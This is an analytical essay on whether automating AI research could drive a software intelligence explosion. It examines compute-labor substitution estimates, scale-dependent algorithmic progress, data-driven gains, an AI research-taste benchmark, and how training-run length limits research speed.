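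If the two inputs matter equally today, σ is 0.71, and labor has grown about 3,000-fold, the formula implies that compute was so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by about 1%. The speedup would have been about 8% at σ = 0.83 and about 41% at σ = 1. The 1% figure is hard to believe, given how much a few good researchers achieved on a handful of chips. If labor and compute instead mattered equally in 2012, labor would be a severe bottleneck now, and companies would gain almost nothing from the chips they are so eager to buy.

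If a company had OpenAI's chips, but its employees thought ten times more slowly and its best researcher was only as good as OpenAI's median one, most people would expect it to make much slower progress. It would then be odd if a comparable improvement over OpenAI's real staff achieved almost nothing, because that would mean human researchers happen to be right at the level where more speed and talent stop helping.

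That coincidence may arise because companies hire people and buy chips until both are useful, and design their research around the mix they have. The imaginary company would suffer partly because its methods and budget suited faster people. A company flooded with AI researchers would also face a mismatch, at least until it reorganized. This weakens the symmetry, but it's hard to see how it could limit research to only two or three times today's speed.

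Skeptics have two better replies. One is to count large experiments instead of chips, since the number of experiments near the size of the biggest training runs has grown far less than compute has. The other is to drop the assumption that labor and compute limit progress in the same way. In an asymmetric model, more compute always helps, while labor multiplies the result only up to some cap, perhaps tenfold, that doesn't depend on the amount of compute. Such a model is consistent with the enormous growth in compute since 2012 and still limits what AI researchers can add. But it also has the strange implication that a company that keeps expanding its staff and chips together will eventually gain nothing from more staff. The high salaries that AI companies pay suggest they haven't reached that point.

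The historical argument is therefore strong evidence against a low σ between labor and raw compute, but it provides much less evidence about a cap from another source.

### AI researchers need chips too

The opening example left out the compute needed to run the company's extra researchers. Whitfill and Wu count this inference compute separately from the compute used for experiments. In their model, the number of AI researchers equals software efficiency times inference compute, divided by the compute each one needs.

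The ceiling on research speed is proportional to experimental compute, so it falls when a company moves chips from experiments to running AI researchers. At σ = 0.71, moving half the experimental chips lowers the ceiling from 5.7 times today's speed to 2.8. Suppose instead that 20% of the chips are enough to run AI researchers equal to a hundred times the present staff. With equal weights, research becomes 3.2 times as fast at σ = 0.71, compared with 3.9 if the researchers had needed no chips. At σ = 1, it becomes 8.9 times as fast instead of 10.

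As software improves, AI researchers need less compute to run. If each one needs a tenth as much, the same workforce goes from using 20% of the chips to 2%, and the company can use the freed chips for experiments or more researchers. The better choice depends on σ. If σ is below 1, the company soon has plenty of researchers but too few experiments, so the best share of chips for AI researchers falls. If σ is above 1, that share rises, and if σ is exactly 1, it stays the same.

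In principle, outsiders could learn about σ by watching how a company divides its chips. The recent jump in OpenAI's use of research compute for coding inference is weak evidence for a high σ, because it came as coding agents were becoming useful enough for wide use, and a company adopting a new kind of worker will give it more compute whatever the value of σ. The division would be more informative once AI does most of the research labor.

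### What if experiments get cheaper?

So far K has been a fixed quantity of chips. Forethought's remaining reply is that researchers need experiments, and better algorithms let the same chips run more of them.

An alternative to the plain CES formula builds this in. It keeps both the number of chips, K, and the number of researchers, L, constant, and lets better software, A, make each of them more productive:

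dA/dt = δ · (K · A^x)^p · (L · A^y)^q · A^(1−β)

The exponents p and q measure how strongly progress responds to experiments and to labor. The exponent x measures how far better software stretches the chips: at x = 1, doubling efficiency doubles the number of useful experiments, and at x = 0 it adds none. Similarly, y measures how far better software increases the work that researchers do. Because K and L are constant, one can collect the powers of A:

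dA/dt = constant · A^(1 − β + p·x + q·y)

Progress keeps accelerating if p·x + q·y is greater than β. As an invented example, suppose p and q are both 0.4, β is 0.6 and y is 1. If the compute needed per experiment doesn't fall (x = 0), the left side is 0.4 and progress fades. At x = 0.5, the left side is 0.6, equal to β. At x = 1, it is 0.8, and progress keeps accelerating on the same chips.

This model multiplies its inputs together, so it assumes σ = 1. To test the bottleneck argument properly, one can put the stretched inputs into the CES formula instead. If x and y are both 1, experiments and labor grow at the same rate, neither becomes scarce, and acceleration again requires r > 1, whatever σ is. If σ is below 1 and x is smaller than y, experiments still become the bottleneck, but the ceiling rises as the software improves. Acceleration in the long run then requires x · r > 1.

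Forethought's reply in effect sets x at 1 for experiments on models of a given capability. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that x could be much lower, because software progress may do little to reduce the compute that the necessary experiments use. This would happen if researchers had to test ideas on models nearly as large as the newest ones, because they would use each gain in efficiency to make the test models more capable. With σ below 1 and r at 1.5, x would have to be above two-thirds, so each doubling of software efficiency would have to allow more than about 1.6 times as many useful experiments.

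## What do data from AI companies show about substituting labor for compute?

The values of σ discussed so far come from factories, from judgment or from the broad history of AI. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research itself, using figures for OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). One of their estimates implies that labor replaces compute easily, but the other implies that adding researchers achieves almost nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

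### How prices can reveal σ

Oberfield and Raval inferred σ from how factories responded to differences in wages. Whitfill and Wu applied the same logic to AI companies, using the large change in the price of compute. As compute gets cheaper relative to labor, a company will buy far more of it per employee if it can easily replace people with compute, but will keep nearly the same mix if it needs the two in fixed proportions.

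If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs for the research they want to do, the CES formula implies:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

K/L is research compute per employee, w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. The slope from regressing log(K/L) on log(w/p) estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to labor, a company buys 5 times as much per employee at σ = 0.7, 10 times as much at σ = 1, and 380 times as much at σ = 2.58. Compute's share of the budget falls at σ = 0.7, stays the same at σ = 1 and rises at σ = 2.58.

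Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to 27 company-years, although the periods they list add up to 25. They gave each company its own baseline, so the estimate depends on how each company changed over time, not on lasting differences between companies such as DeepMind and DeepSeek. They also assumed that AI did none of the research labor before 2025.

### Two answers from the same data

With raw compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labor and compute (σ) is 2.58. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 in a simulation-based version. If σ is above 1, fixed compute puts no ceiling on the speed of research.

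The second version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, whose size grows with the company's largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu calculate this number as research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. If an experiment using a thousandth of a full run's compute is reliable, the factor is 1,000. The factor's value doesn't affect σ as long as it stays constant.

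This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 in the simulation. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, researchers and experiments are perfect complements, so adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

The same purchases can support both answers, as a hypothetical company illustrates. Over several years, wages stay flat and the price of compute falls by 90%. The company's largest training run and its research compute both grow a hundredfold, and its staff triples.

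When compute rather than experiments is the unit, the company responded to a tenfold price drop by buying 33 times as much per employee, so σ is about 1.5. But a near-frontier experiment now uses a hundred times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much as before. The company runs the same number of these experiments as before, which is a third as many per employee. When near-frontier experiments are the unit, a tenfold price rise has cut purchases per employee only threefold, so σ is about 0.5.

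In both calculations, staff costs have fallen as a share of the budget. This suggests that a company is replacing staff with compute if compute got cheaper, but that it has to spend more on compute because it can't do without it if experiments got more expensive.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
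| Main analysis | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is true for near-frontier experiments, but the raw-compute estimates vary more. From 2020 onward, their standard error is about 0.67, so the data are also consistent with a σ of 1 or less. With the different compute prices, σ falls below 1, though not by a statistically significant amount. The choice of price matters because better algorithms may let each hour of chip time do more useful experimental work. If so, compute has become cheaper than its rental price suggests, and the same purchases imply a lower σ. Even a σ of 0.89 would put the ceiling at about 30 times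 today's speed, with two-thirds of the weight on compute.

### Do only large experiments count?

Even if better software lets a company run more experiments of a given kind, skeptics can argue that these are the wrong experiments, because some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. If only tests near the size of the biggest runs are informative, x is 0 in the model at the end of the previous section.

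Forethought responds that researchers may be able to extrapolate from tests that use an ever smaller fraction of a company's compute. It also points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has dropped significantly over ten years. Forethought argues that algorithmic progress would have slowed if these experiments had been holding research back, and it didn't.

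The second answer shows only that near-frontier experiments weren't the tightest limit for the whole decade. The world may once have had more of them than its few researchers could use, in which case losing some of the surplus would not have slowed research. They could still become the limit once AI researchers are plentiful.

Even as the world's total number of large experiments falls, a single company can keep its own number steady by expanding its experimental compute as fast as its training runs. OpenAI seems not to have been short of large experiments in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development that year, including about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. The other $4.5 billion could have paid for 900 experiments, each costing 1% as much as all those final runs together. The true number was lower,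 since some of the money went to generating data and training models that OpenAI never released.

The extrapolation factor may be the more promising way around the limit. If AI researchers learned to get the same information from tests a tenth the size, a company could run ten times as many useful tests on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu hold the factor constant, which is reasonable for estimating σ from the past but leaves out one of the main things that better researchers might improve.

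Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They read the limited data as ruling out a software-driven intelligence explosion if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the size of training runs, but they consider it unclear whether it does. Small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, though researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales.

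### A ratio that nobody measured

Research compute is the least certain number in the analysis. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They had no comparable figures for the other companies or years, so they estimated each company's training compute from its published models and assumed that research compute was always a third of it.

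Later work suggests a very different ratio. Epoch AI notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates "research" from "training", and that much of what it calls training may not be final runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending before going public:

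| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs | Other spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

Under Whitfill and Wu's ratio, the figure in the last column would be 33 cents. The comparison isn't exact, because research uses chips less efficiently than final training runs do, so a dollar buys fewer calculations. That difference seems unlikely to explain a gap of ten times or more.

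A mistake of this size might not change the estimate of σ. If true research compute was always nine times training compute, every value of K in the regression is too low by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, that moves the whole line down without changing its slope, which determines σ. The ratio can even differ between companies without affecting σ, because each company has its own baseline.

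The estimates change if the ratio between research compute and the size of the largest training run changed over time. Suppose the invented company's research compute grew only fiftyfold while its largest training run grew a hundredfold. It then bought 17 times as much compute per employee, not 33 times, and σ for raw compute falls from 1.5 to 1.2. It also ran half as many near-frontier experiments as before, or a sixth as many per employee, and σ for those rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Both estimates move closer to 1. If Forethought is right that large experiments have become scarcer, and this happened inside the companies as well as worldwide, the two results may be further apart than they should be. But no figures show how the ratio changed at any of the four companies.

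The assumption affects the second estimate most. The number of near-frontier experiments depends on research compute divided by training compute, and Whitfill and Wu set that fraction to one-third for every company in every year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a constant number of experiments and could make the result badly wrong. If researchers and experiments were perfect complements and the number of experiments never changed, the companies would have had no reason to hire more researchers. But headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. So either the number of experiments grew, or σ is above zero, or most of the new employees weren't researchers.

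Whitfill and Wu also present evidence against the raw-compute version. If it were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the effect of prices, but σ fell from 2.58 to −0.10. This, too, is weaker evidence than it looks, because research compute is a third of training compute by assumption. The outcome in the regression is therefore effectively training compute per employee, and with training compute held constant, only headcount can vary. The −0.10 means that, among company-years with similar training compute, headcount hardly varied with relative prices.

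### Staff, wages and scaling

The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include everyone from researchers to sales staff. As with the compute ratio, this doesn't bias the estimate if researchers' share of the staff stayed constant. That share probably changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and had a popular product to sell. If the company hired other staff faster than researchers, compute per researcher grew faster than the data show, and the estimate of σ for raw compute is too low.

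Errors in the wage data could bias the estimate of σ upward. Whitfill and Wu had financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For other companies and years, they used job postings, salary websites, visa records and news reports, and assumed that salary made up 40% of total pay. If stock became a larger share of pay in later years, labor costs rose faster than they estimated, and the same purchases of labor and compute imply a lower σ. The DeepMind-only results use the best wage data but include only 11 observations.

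Companies also bought more compute during these years because they learned that larger models trained on more data perform better. Compute was getting cheaper at the same time, so a regression on prices can overstate how much of the increase was due to the price drop. This would inflate σ in the raw-compute version. Using local wages to isolate price changes doesn't fully solve the problem, because wages may also have risen over the same years.

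Like the manufacturing studies, the analysis also leaves out the effect of smarter or faster workers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Cunningham and colleagues wrote with Whitfill and Wu, calls the earlier findings "inconclusive". Other modelers have set the question aside. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, cites the possible bottleneck but leaves it out of its model. A developer would therefore be unwise to rely on either estimate when deciding whether its AI could be speeding up research. The estimate near zero would suggest that a large speed-up is impossible without more experiments, but it comes from data in which the number of experiments was assumed.

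### What compute's share of spending implies

The two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill gave to compute comes from OpenAI's budget. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, so compute was 59% of the total. When Ho and Whitfill counted only research staff, added pay in stock and included a wider range of research spending, compute's share rose to about 75%. They used the average, about two-thirds.

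With that weight and σ = 1, one has to divide r by three before comparing it with the threshold of 1. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three fields of AI ran from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with r in this range and no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. With the correction for compute, the same estimates imply an acceleration that fades:

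| Compute's share of research spending | r needed for sustained acceleration | Lowest estimate (1.2) after correction | Highest estimate (1.9) after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 59% | 2.4 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| 67% | 3.0 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 75% | 4.0 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

Every corrected estimate is below 1, even with equal weights. Compute's share could also be higher than 75%. If all of the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on compute outside its final runs went to experiments, the share would be 87%, using the same salaries, and r would have to exceed 7. The 87% figure is too high, because it leaves out stock compensation and includes some compute that wasn't used for experiments.

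The correction assumes that better software doesn't let the same chips run more useful experiments. If each doubling of software efficiency instead lets them run 1.4 times as many, then with two-thirds of the weight on compute, research effort grows two-thirds as fast as software efficiency, and the corrected range is 0.8 to 1.27. Ho and Whitfill's estimates are thus compatible with either outcome, depending on how many more useful experiments better software allows.

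Hiring difficulties can also distort the budget shares. If a company would gain more from another excellent researcher than from spending the same amount on chips, but can't find anyone to hire, labor's share of its budget understates the value of labor. AI systems that do research might be most useful in that situation.

### Tests that could settle it

The most direct test is to deliberately vary the inputs. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomized trials to estimate σ. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such a trial among the data they wanted. They suggest that companies randomly vary both the labor and the compute that teams receive, and acknowledge that this would be expensive. Using AI labor instead of human labor would make it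 cheaper.

Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The first two answers would be a useful check on how much weight compute deserves, but they would reveal little about σ unless it is close to zero. Doubling the researchers has almost the same effect at σ = 0.71 as at σ = 1, and no manager can estimate that effect precisely enough to tell the two values apart. If σ were zero, doubling the researchers wouldn't speed up progress at all, so the survey could at least test Whitfill and Wu's second result. To distinguish the other values, the survey would have to ask about ten or a hundred times as many researchers, and a trial would have to provide that many. AI labor makes such a trial more realistic.

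The closest thing to such a trial is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured how far better choices of experiment can make up for a shortage of compute. A model proposes experiments on one of eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries them out using up to 40 hours of computing time on a single chip. Human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt on each problem served as the baseline. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the best model tested, matched the experts' results with 2.3 times less computing time (95% range 1.15 to 4.37).

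Jaffe and Sherburn also varied the amount of labor while keeping the model the same. They made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran until it had written a minimum amount of text. It then used computing time 1.38 times as efficiently, though the 95% range is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. The total cost of a run rose by 53%. At the average cost they report for Opus 5.5, this means spending roughly $140 more to save about $28 of chip time, so a company would do better to buy the chip time. A team waiting for results might still pay for the thinking, because the test measures how long one chip has to run, and a second chip wouldn't necessarily bring the answer sooner.

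These results suggest that more capable AI researchers can replace some experimental compute, and that extra thinking by the same model is a more expensive and less certain way to do so. They don't give a value for σ, because estimating it would require varying labor and compute over a wide range. The problems were also unusually convenient, since scoring typically took less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the compute advantage of the two models they tested fell by about half, but the drop wasn't statistically significant with so few problems. Because every experiment ran on a single chip, the test also can't show whether well-chosen small experiments can replace the large ones that skeptics consider essential.

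## Do better algorithms depend on larger training runs?

Experiments help researchers find better algorithms, but the value of an algorithm can depend on the size of the training run that uses it. Some algorithmic changes save the same fraction of compute in small and large models. Others, which researchers call scale-dependent, save a much larger fraction in large models than the little they save in small ones, so a company gets their full benefit only by making its largest runs larger.

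Scale dependence creates a second compute bottleneck. A company could run all the experiments it wants and still gain little if its discoveries help only in training runs too large for it to afford. Scale dependence also casts doubt on the estimates of r, the returns to research. Researchers usually measure software progress as the improvement that remains after they account for growth in training compute. If an old idea becomes more valuable because training runs have grown, this method counts the extra value as new progress from research.

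### Where past progress came from

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train language models 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the innovations responsible. They trained small models with and without several well-known innovations, most of which individually made training less than twice as efficient. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for other innovations raised the total to about 76 times, which left a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

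They then tested whether some gains grow with scale by comparing Transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that Transformers replaced. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. Even the largest was about a fiftieth the size of the full GPT-2. All the models learned from the same web text. The final experiments took three days on eight chips.

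Gundlach and colleagues found in the first version of their study that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations of training compute and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16, according to Anson Ho of Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Their revised figures are 7.9 and 29.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows because its error falls faster as training compute increases. The avoidable part of a model's prediction error shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage thus grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute.

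Extending these curves to the size of real training runs gives very large gains. The first version estimated a total gain of over 20,000-fold at 10^23 operations, counting other innovations along with the Transformer. The revised version estimates 3,360-fold at 1.3×10^22 operations, roughly the compute used to train a notable model in 2023.

Two changes account for most of the 3,360-fold gain. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a change in how developers divide training compute between a bigger model and more text contributes a factor of 3.7. Influential advice from 2020 was to use most of any extra compute to make the model bigger, but in 2022 the Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow equally. The efficiency lost by following the older advice increases with the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the factor of 3.7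 from published formulas, assuming that developers had followed the advice of the time. Everything else they counted contributes a combined factor of only 2.6.

Algorithmic progress can look steady even when researchers find few new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern models that all use the same algorithm, each trained with more compute than the last. The algorithm seems to improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but shows no improvement when measured against an ordinary Transformer, because it is the same throughout the series.

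### How far can anyone extrapolate?

Ho points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, or below 10^17 for the LSTMs, so the 20,000-fold figure requires extrapolating over at least five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the slopes therefore change the estimate greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the measured result at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The estimate has also changed between versions. The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for the 2026 ICML conference gives 6,930-fold by 2023, about twice the current figure for that year.

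The comparison may also understate how well LSTMs can scale with better settings, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Cunningham and colleagues write that the study shows "conclusively" that past progress favored large scales, but that is too strong for evidence from models this small.

Tests of other designs at larger scales support the idea that some algorithms give larger gains at larger scales. A mixture-of-experts model saves compute by using only some of its parameters for each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that this doubles efficiency at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10^20. The studies differ on the size of the advantage, but in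 both it grows with compute.

A separate question is whether researchers need large runs to *discover* these algorithms. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) argued that the biggest advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. In the team's tests on a model with 165 million parameters, three changes that work at any scale gave a combined 3.5-fold gain. The team compared this with published estimates of 10- to 50-fold for the Transformer in large models. A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that the team had tested only one scale-dependent change, and that the Transformer is a huge improvement even in very small models.

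Gundlach's results favor the critic on this point. Researchers could hardly overlook a design that is eight times as efficient at 10^15 operations. They would have more trouble spotting an algorithm that helped only in large tests. Gundlach and colleagues think such algorithms may exist, but the Transformer isn't one.

### When training compute stops growing

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the bottleneck with two formulas. Let A be the quality of a company's algorithms, T its training compute and C the capability of its models. Forecasters usually assume that C = A · T, so better algorithms always help. In an extreme scale-dependent case:

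C = min(A, T) · T

Here min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. Suppose training compute stays at 8 while AI researchers keep improving the algorithms:

| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | C = A · T | C = min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| 16 | 8 | 128 | 64 |
| 32 | 8 | 256 | 64 |
| 32 | 16 | 512 | 256 |
| 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

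The formulas agree until A reaches 8. After that, capability stalls at T², or 64, however good the algorithms become. Researchers could not predict the stall from earlier data, because both formulas fit that data equally well.

But the company still has the better algorithms. When it doubles its training compute from 8 to 16, capability quadruples. An evaluator who judged AI's contribution to research only by the capability of finished models would have seen no progress while A rose from 8 to 32, and then a sudden jump.

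The stall would also occur only if compute stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year. While that growth continues, developers will be able to use algorithms that need larger runs. Scale dependence is therefore a better argument against a long software-only acceleration than against a doubling of research speed at a company that is still adding compute.

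### Progress from better data

Algorithms may not be the main source of software progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares Qwen3 with Llama 2, an older model. The two have nearly the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to its training data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to text and exercises chosen or written to teach particular skills. Millidge argues from experience and offers no detailed measurements.

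In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han trained models using different combinations of public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Their runs used up to 10^19 operations per model, over a hundred times more than Gundlach's LSTM runs. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Upgrading both made it 15 times as efficient over the six years, or about 1.57-fold a year, which is much less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the separate gains.

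If data drives progress, fixed training compute may be less of an obstacle. AI researchers could filter text, write exercises and test the results on small models. Patel and Han accept that automation might speed up this work a lot. Ho suggests that better practice environments for reinforcement learning might even be enough to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues are more hopeful about such practice data than about filtering web text, which they expect to give a one-time boost.

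The benefits of better data can also depend on scale, and sometimes they shrink as training runs grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a small sample of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions of that sample. Filtering helped when compute was scarce, but with a large enough model and enough training, the unfiltered sample gave better results than all five. They predict that the same could happen with an archive of 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) once training runs reach about 10^30 operations, at least a thousand times the compute of today's largest runs. Filtering should therefore remain useful to a company whose compute stays near present levels.

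Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, is less useful for a software-only loop. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. That counts as a big efficiency gain in the data, but the small model needs a better one to learn from, so distillation doesn't by itself let a company go beyond its best existing model.

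### Has capability grown without more compute?

In February 2026, Ho noted that capabilities had improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent algorithms explain this poorly, because their benefits should have slowed when compute growth did. Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause.

Comparisons of many models give mixed evidence. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used the scores of thousands of models to estimate the best performance developers could get from a given amount of compute in the main phase of training. This limit stayed fairly stable over time on four of six benchmarks, but kept rising in mathematics. The stability is weaker evidence for a compute bottleneck than it seems, because the main test checked whether the limit from one period still held in the next,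 and most periods lasted three months. If software efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given score falls by only about a quarter in three months, which would be easy to miss.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports much larger changes in small models. The compute needed for a modest score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. It also finds that the performance of the most advanced models depends mainly on scale. Gundlach and colleagues instead expect the largest gains at the largest scales. Data and distillation could explain part of the disagreement, since Gundlach's experiments kept the data fixed.

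### Could researchers adapt to fixed compute?

In principle, AI researchers could get around the bottleneck by finding many improvements that work at any scale, or a few that greatly help models of the size the company can already train. Ho suspects this is hard, because otherwise people would already have done it.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. Nobody had much reason to look for the best algorithm at a fixed size, except in places such as universities, where compute is scarce. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors work on whatever the available resources make profitable. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that work better without larger runs.

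This reply weakens the inference from history, but it doesn't show that there is much to find. Most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues found to work equally well at every scale gave small gains, and their effects overlapped. According to Forethought, the changes made to the Transformer since 2017 would have given a 3.5-fold gain if their separate effects had multiplied, but together they gave only a 1.3-fold gain. Many small improvements may therefore add up to less than their separate effects suggest.

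### Two corrections to r

Ho estimates software progress at about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The estimate covers all of training, including the later stages that teach models to reason. The interval is wide because developers rarely disclose training compute and benchmarks soon become too easy to track progress. The studies Ho reviewed range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their margins of error. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

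Many calculations of r assume that efficiency only triples each year, and a faster rate raises r. Scale dependence lowers r, because some of the progress came from larger training runs rather than from research effort.

Forethought's notes give a rough idea of the size of this second correction. In the first version of Gundlach's figures, efficiency rose 21,400-fold as training runs grew, but it would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. The time that efficiency took to double would have been about 13 months instead of 7. On a logarithmic scale, which is what matters for r, about half of the progress disappears. The table applies both corrections, assuming that research effort triples each year:

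| Software progress per year | r if research gets all the credit | r if half the progress came from larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 3× | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 10× | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| 50× | 3.6 | 1.8 |

At Ho's central estimate, the two corrections nearly cancel, so r is again close to 1. Accounting for scarce experiments can raise the threshold for r to 2 or more, which is higher than any figure in the last column.

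The share of one-half is very uncertain, however. It is based on algorithms alone, so it may be too high if most progress comes from data. It also applies to compute held at 10^18 operations, whereas a company that stopped expanding its compute today would stop at a level where the Transformer has already delivered enormous gains. That company's further progress would depend on how much its *next* discoveries achieved at that level, and the history of the Transformer is little guide to that. Forethought adds that larger runs may make new kinds of algorithms worth finding, so there might be more to discover if an acceleration began after more years of growth in compute.

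Ho came to think a software intelligence explosion was less likely, but didn't think the bottlenecks were strong enough to rule one out.

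## How much do slow training runs and sequential experiments hold research back?

A company that is short of compute for experiments or training can buy more chips, but that does much less to reduce waiting time. Training adjusts a model in a long series of steps, each starting from the result of the last, so even a huge cluster needs weeks or months for a frontier run. Some experiments can't start until others have finished. A better training algorithm also doesn't make the AIs doing the research smarter until someone has trained a model with it.

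### A six-month cycle

Suppose a company does three months of research, spends three months training a model that uses the results, and then starts again. If AI makes the research ten times as fast but doesn't change the training time, the cycle shrinks from 6 months to 3.3, so new models arrive 1.8 times as often. Amdahl's law applies here too. Even instant research would only double the rate, because training would still take three months.

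Shorter training runs change the result a great deal:

| Length of training run | Cycle with research 10× as fast | Speed-up over the six-month cycle | Speed-up with instant research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.3 months | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 month | 1.3 months | 4.6 | 6 |
| Half a month | 0.8 months | 7.5 | 12 |

On the same chips, a one-month run uses a third as much compute as a three-month run, so the model will be worse unless algorithms have become three times as efficient. If efficiency triples every year at the old pace, research at ten times that pace would triple it in about five weeks. The company has to make up for the lost compute only once, and it keeps the shorter cycle afterward.

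A company can also keep improving a model after the main training run. If these improvements add half a generation of progress in each cycle, the company in the first row makes 1.5 generations of progress every 3.3 months, and its speed-up rises from 1.8 to 2.7. Chan and colleagues list both workarounds, more efficient training and repeated improvement of the same model, but say it is unclear how far either can go.

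The example also wrongly assumes that research stops while a model trains. At ten times the old speed, researchers could do up to thirty months of work during a three-month run, and the next model could use all of it. The true figure would be lower, since some of that work would depend on lessons from the model still in training. Each new model would be a much bigger advance on the last, although new models would arrive no more often than before.

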